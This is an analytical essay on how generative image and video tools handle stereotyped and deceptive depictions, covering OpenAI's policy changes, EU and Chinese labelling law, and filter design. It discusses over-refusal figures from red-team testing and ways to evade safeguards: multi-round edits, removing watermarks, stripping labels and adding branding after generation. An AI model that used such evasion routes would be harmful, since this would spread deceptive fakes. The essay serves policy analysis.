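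By March 2025 OpenAI was testing whether its image generators repeated Google's mistake of changing a person's expected race. Its example prompts included "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". GPT-4o's generator met expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. So OpenAI expects its generator to show a person of the requested race even when a user openly asks for a stereotype, but the test doesn't measure how demeaning the rest of the picture is.

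OpenAI loosened its rules on offensive images in the same month. It began to allow pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out. It also began to allow hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts, as long as the picture did not clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* lists pictures that may reinforce certain stereotypes among those newly allowed.

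Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company wanted to replace blanket refusals with a narrower focus on real-world harm, and to be humble about how much it could foresee. She also argued that a refusal can itself be insulting. ChatGPT used to turn down requests to make someone in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive. According to OpenAI's own document, a more permissive approach to borderline cases also lets the company learn from how people use the tool.

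The document also shows the downside of refusals. Outside testers tried to get violent, abusive or hateful pictures out of the generator, and OpenAI turned their attempts into 1,266 test cases. It then compared safeguards that blocked only prompts and finished images with safeguards that also let the chatbot decline the request.

| Test | Safeguards | Forbidden images produced | Acceptable requests refused |
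|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | Blocking only | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | Blocking and chatbot refusals | 4.8% | 20.5% |
| Prompts modelled on real use, all subjects | Blocking only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Prompts modelled on real use, all subjects | Blocking and chatbot refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On difficult cases, letting the chatbot refuse prevented nearly half of the forbidden images but more than doubled the mistaken refusals. On everyday prompts, it made little difference to either. The mistaken refusals were therefore concentrated among borderline requests, which is where satire and drama about prejudice usually fall.

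### Where a rule can act

A company can enforce a rule at several points between the request and the audience, and it has different information at each.

| Point | What the company can check there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The wording and any uploaded picture | The caption, the audience and the user's purpose |
| Finished clip | Faces, speech, logos, realism | How the user will present it |
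| Mark on the file | Whether a particular tool made it | Whether its claim is true, and any copy that has lost the mark |
| Account | How many similar clips one user makes | Work spread over several accounts or tools |
| Place of publication | The caption, the audience, payments, and similar clips by other makers | The origin of a clip without a mark |

Some developers start enforcing their rules during training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers filter unwanted material from the training data and then train the model to refuse certain requests. Meta, for instance, listed "hateful and harmful activities" among the risks it wanted such training to reduce in Llama 2. This approach works best for things a model can do without, such as instructions for making weapons. It is less suited to stereotyped videos, because a useful video generator must be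 able to show the ordinary people and places in them, such as women, reporters and grocery stores.

Labelling of AI-generated files has improved. ChatGPT's pictures now contain C2PA metadata, a signed record of how a file was made, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. The watermark helps when a platform strips the metadata, although Wu and colleagues cite a technique that can remove watermarks too. When critics complained in December 2025 that people could easily hide Sora's visible watermark, OpenAI replied that dealing with deceptive content needs "an ecosystem-wide effort", according to Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits*.

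That reply is partly self-serving, but the platform does have more information than the generator. Since May 2026, YouTube has automatically labelled realistic synthetic videos that it detects when their uploaders have not disclosed them. OpenAI can withdraw a user's access, and xAI has introduced an identifier that helps trace abusive API requests.

### Why a harmless sentence defeats a filter

A dramatist, a teacher, a charity making an information film and someone planning another Atlanta interview could all type "a woman tells a reporter about her benefits". When they all use the same sentence, its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so a filter can't use it to tell them apart.

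In this example, with invented numbers, 50 of every 1,000 people who type the sentence intend to deceive. A filter that refuses the sentence stops those 50 but also turns away the other 950, while a filter that allows it serves all 1,000, including the 50. No amount of training on that sentence alone can teach a filter to tell the two groups apart.

Further details in a request can help identify deceivers. Suppose that deceivers are 20 times as likely as other users to ask for a real television station's microphone. The probability that someone who adds this detail is a deceiver then rises from 5% to about 51%. A ban on real broadcasters' branding would therefore stop many more deceivers for each honest user it blocked than a ban on depicting women discussing benefits. It would remove one of the details that made the Atlanta clip look authentic, while satirists could still invent a station.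 It also fits existing bans on deceit and impersonation. But a determined maker could add the logo afterwards with ordinary editing software.

The same goes for most of what makes the scene harmful. The maker can add the caption and dub a new voice after downloading the clip. Wu and colleagues point out that users can also refine an image over many rounds of small edits, so testing a filter on single prompts only partly shows how well it works.

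Checking the finished clip catches some stereotyped depictions. If a woman in the clip boasts of selling $2,000 worth of food stamps, a model reading the transcript can notice that she describes a crime. But characters in television dramas about benefit fraud describe such crimes too, and the drama may be sympathetic to them. The difference is whether viewers know they are watching fiction.

Repetition is even harder to regulate, because a stereotype is a pattern across many clips. A hundred clips of Black women who cheat, with no clips of Black women doing anything else, suggest something about Black women in general, yet each clip could pass inspection as a story about one invented woman. Only someone who counts across requests can see the pattern, and if a hundred users each made one clip, only the platform that shows the clips can see it.

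### Four ways to treat the request

A company that receives the sentence about the woman and the reporter has roughly four choices. No experiment has compared them, so the effects in the table are inferences from research on labels, corrections and repeated exposure.

| Treatment | Event claim: "she sold her food stamps" | Group claim: "people on food stamps cheat" | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
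| Refuse | Does not arise, unless the maker uses another tool | Gains no new example from this tool | Dramatists, and recipients telling their own stories |
| Allow with a label | Somewhat less believable while the label survives | No known effect | Makers of accurate content |
| Allow only if visibly unrealistic | Much less believable | Probably little changed | Makers of realistic drama |
| Allow, but limit repetition | As believable as before | May strengthen more slowly | Studios and satirists who publish often |

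Refusal is the only treatment that could prevent the event claim altogether, but makers can switch to other tools. Full Fact kept finding anti-migrant fakes for months after Sora's app closed, although nobody has counted how many makers gave up when they lost it. Refusal is also unlikely to do much about the group claim, which spread for decades without video. Viewer A, who started out thinking it 60% likely that the fraud was common, would still think so.

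The refusal would also affect everyone else who wanted the scene. A charity could not show claimants what to expect from an interview. A recipient could not make a film about her own life, and a satirist could not parody people who believe in welfare queens. A journalist explaining how fakes work would have to use someone else's fake. The stereotyped group might lose most, because AlDahoul and colleagues found that more varied pictures lowered stereotyped estimates, and an overcautious filter on race and benefits would block varied pictures along with hostile ones.

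Labels interfere much less with legitimate uses. They slightly lower belief in misleading posts and do little harm to satire or drama. But they also lower belief in accurate posts, which hurts journalists and campaigners who use AI to illustrate something true. A recipient who used a generated figure to describe her real experience, perhaps to hide her identity, would be less convincing. The evidence also suggests that labels may not weaken the claim about the group, since readers who knew that an AI had written a political argument found it as persuasive as everyone else did. Labels can also be lost when content is copied, as happened in Atlanta's case.

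The company could instead require animation, puppets or another style that nobody would mistake for a recording. This ought to weaken the claim that the event happened more than a label can, because people who copy the clip cannot crop out its style. Some viewers might still believe it, since some people in Barari and colleagues' experiment believed the scandal even when they saw it as an open impersonation. That skit used a live performer, and a cartoon would presumably fool fewer people, but nobody seems to have tested cartoons against realistic clips of the same stereotype.

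An unrealistic style leaves the claim about the group intact and may even sharpen it. The racist monkey videos on TikTok did not believably depict real events, but viewers still understood the message. Caricature is an old form of racist propaganda. A ban on realism would also give people with cameras and actors an advantage over those without, including members of the depicted group who want to tell a serious story. It would hardly affect satirists, and news organisations already use animation for reconstructions.

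Limiting repetition instead allows each clip but restricts the number, because the effects accumulate. In the earlier example, each clip caused a 4-point drop and 70% of the drop carried over from each day to the next, so someone who saw a clip every day settled about 13 points below where they started. Someone who sees one clip a week also drops 4 points each time, but is never more than about 4.4 points below the start (4 ÷ (1 − 0.7⁷)), because nearly all of each drop fades before the next clip.

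Those numbers are invented, and the evidence that effects on attitudes add up is mixed. Limits on makers also only loosely limit what viewers see. Someone whose feed includes seven makers, each limited to one clip a week, still sees one a day. An operator like the network in Sri Lanka, which had 128 pages and groups, could spread the work across them. Even so, a cap would make the business less convenient. Wu and colleagues also recommend testing cheap, high-volume services for abuse as thoroughly as flagship models, because low prices make repeated attempts affordable.

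A company that sets a limit must also decide what counts as repetition. If it counts clips about Black women and benefits, it has to define the stereotype, which raises the same problems Google had. Counting all clips avoids this but restricts an animation studio as much as a propagandist. A third option is to let people make the clips but stop paying for them, since many makers appear to do it for the money. Meta already has a rule of this sort for inflammatory treatment of immigration, though it seems to enforce it rarely. Such a rule costs a satirist some income but leaves the satire online.

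Refusing the prompt as typed is hard to justify, because it stops so few deceivers for each honest user it blocks. Refusal is easier to justify if the user adds the purpose, for example by asking for a clip "that people will think is real news, showing that Black women steal benefits". The request then contains both the intent to deceive and the claim about the group, so a filter can refuse it without guessing the user's purpose.

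### The free-expression case against refusal

The usual objection to refusing requests for stereotyped depictions is that most of the blocked content is lawful and much of it is worthwhile. People need to depict prejudice to attack it, and a comedian who mocks the "welfare queen" stereotype has to show it. Filters detect the stereotype but not the purpose of showing it.

A second concern is that a handful of companies supply most of the tools and decide in private what to refuse. When a newspaper or platform removes something offensive, people can often still read it elsewhere and argue about the decision, but when a generator refuses a request, the public has no clip to examine. It is also not obvious that companies are competent to judge claims about groups. Fraud rates are a matter of evidence, but whether a particular story about fraud is unfair to recipients is a political question,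 on which Jang's argument for humility has some force.

In the United States, the law mostly limits the government's power to regulate such content. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, concludes that no recognised exception to the First Amendment, such as obscenity or fighting words, comfortably covers AI-made political misinformation based on hatred. Mei also expects courts to strike down most laws on how platforms moderate content. Since the 1970s, the Supreme Court has increasingly protected editorial autonomy, a publisher's control over what it presents, and it can treat ranking, labelling or removing posts as editorial choices.

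The first reply also comes from that doctrine. The First Amendment restrains the state, not a company that declines to make a racist clip. If moderation is an editorial choice, declining to generate something probably is too, although Mei writes about platforms, not generators. By the same reasoning, laws like those of Texas and Florida, which forbid platforms to discriminate by viewpoint, are as open to challenge as laws that demand more moderation. So the legal argument protects OpenAI's freedom either to generate such clips or to refuse, but it doesn't settle whether refusing is wise.

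Defenders of refusal can also argue that it takes away a convenience, not a right, since the user can still write the scene, draw it or film it with actors. This is a good answer to a television studio, but a poor one to someone who has no money and could not make the film without the generator. People on food stamps are likely to be in that position.

A stronger reply is that the people depicted also have an interest in expressing themselves. A woman who expects strangers to treat her as a cheat may keep quiet about being on benefits, so that fewer of the people who know the programme best take part in public debate. The experiments do not measure this silence, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it against the films and jokes that refusal would prevent.

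Mei argues that the present doctrine does not serve free speech well, because a clause meant to secure public participation has become a general barrier to protecting the conditions for it, including elections free from large-scale deception. This argument supports changing the doctrine, but it does not establish that a ban on stereotyped depictions would be a good use of the change.

In 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act to prohibit AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented. The amending law justifies this interference with free expression by calling the bans "closely tailored". The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and it does not apply if the person consents. A ban on stereotyped clips could not be limited in these ways if the people shown were invented. It would have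 to be justified by harm to a group, and the line between a demeaning depiction and an unflattering one is much harder to draw.

### The labelling duty in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate labelling duties for *providers*, who supply AI systems, and *deployers*, who use them for professional purposes. Providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers who publish a deepfake must tell people clearly that it is artificial, no later than their first exposure to it.

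The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with two delays, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. Providers whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. From 2 February 2027, watermark detectors must be interoperable, so that fact-checkers need not try each company's tool separately. Deepfakes published before 2 August 2026 do not need a label. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

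A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Providers who sign it agree to use at least two kinds of mark and to offer a detector that is in principle free. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists Google among them.

How the law treats stereotyped clips depends on whether they are deepfakes, which it defines as content that resembles existing people, places or events and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine or true. In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include invented people and events that could plausibly exist. The woman in the Atlanta interview therefore qualifies, whatever the maker intended. The TikTok monkeys probably do not, since the Commission's examples of content outside the definition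 include mice arguing about cheese in human language.

Makers of satire, fiction and art must still disclose a deepfake, but they may do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter duty covers satire only if the satire is evident to the audience, and a clip that is both informative and creative falls under the ordinary duty. A fake street interview in the format of local news would have trouble qualifying as evident satire.

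The exemption for private individuals is more generous. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to label it. Anyone who regularly earns money from such activity counts as professional, so the labelling duty formally applies to the operators of monetised anti-migrant pages when they generate deepfakes. It applies even to those living in Sri Lanka or Pakistan, because the Commission considers that anyone who posts a deepfake on the open internet foresees its use in the EU, but collecting a fine from them would be difficult.

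The largest gap concerns reposting, which is how the Atlanta interview became famous. Its maker had tagged it as AI, but people copied it to other platforms without the tag. They had not used an AI system, and the Commission says that those who merely pass on others' synthetic content are not deployers. It "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not oblige them to. The EU's Digital Services Act does require very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent marking of deceptive images and video as one way to do so. That provision covers fakes made with or without AI, so it could also apply to the real woman's joke that someone edited to look serious.

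Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have covered services that distribute synthetic content as well as those that generate it. Under Chinese law, a label does not excuse a false claim. Wu and colleagues describe a man who was held in custody over a video of an invented bridge collapse in Chongqing, although the video carried an AI label. Applying that approach to a stereotyped clip would require officials to decide whether a claim about a group is false and to punish people who imply it, which would restrict speech far more than a company's refusal to generate the clip.
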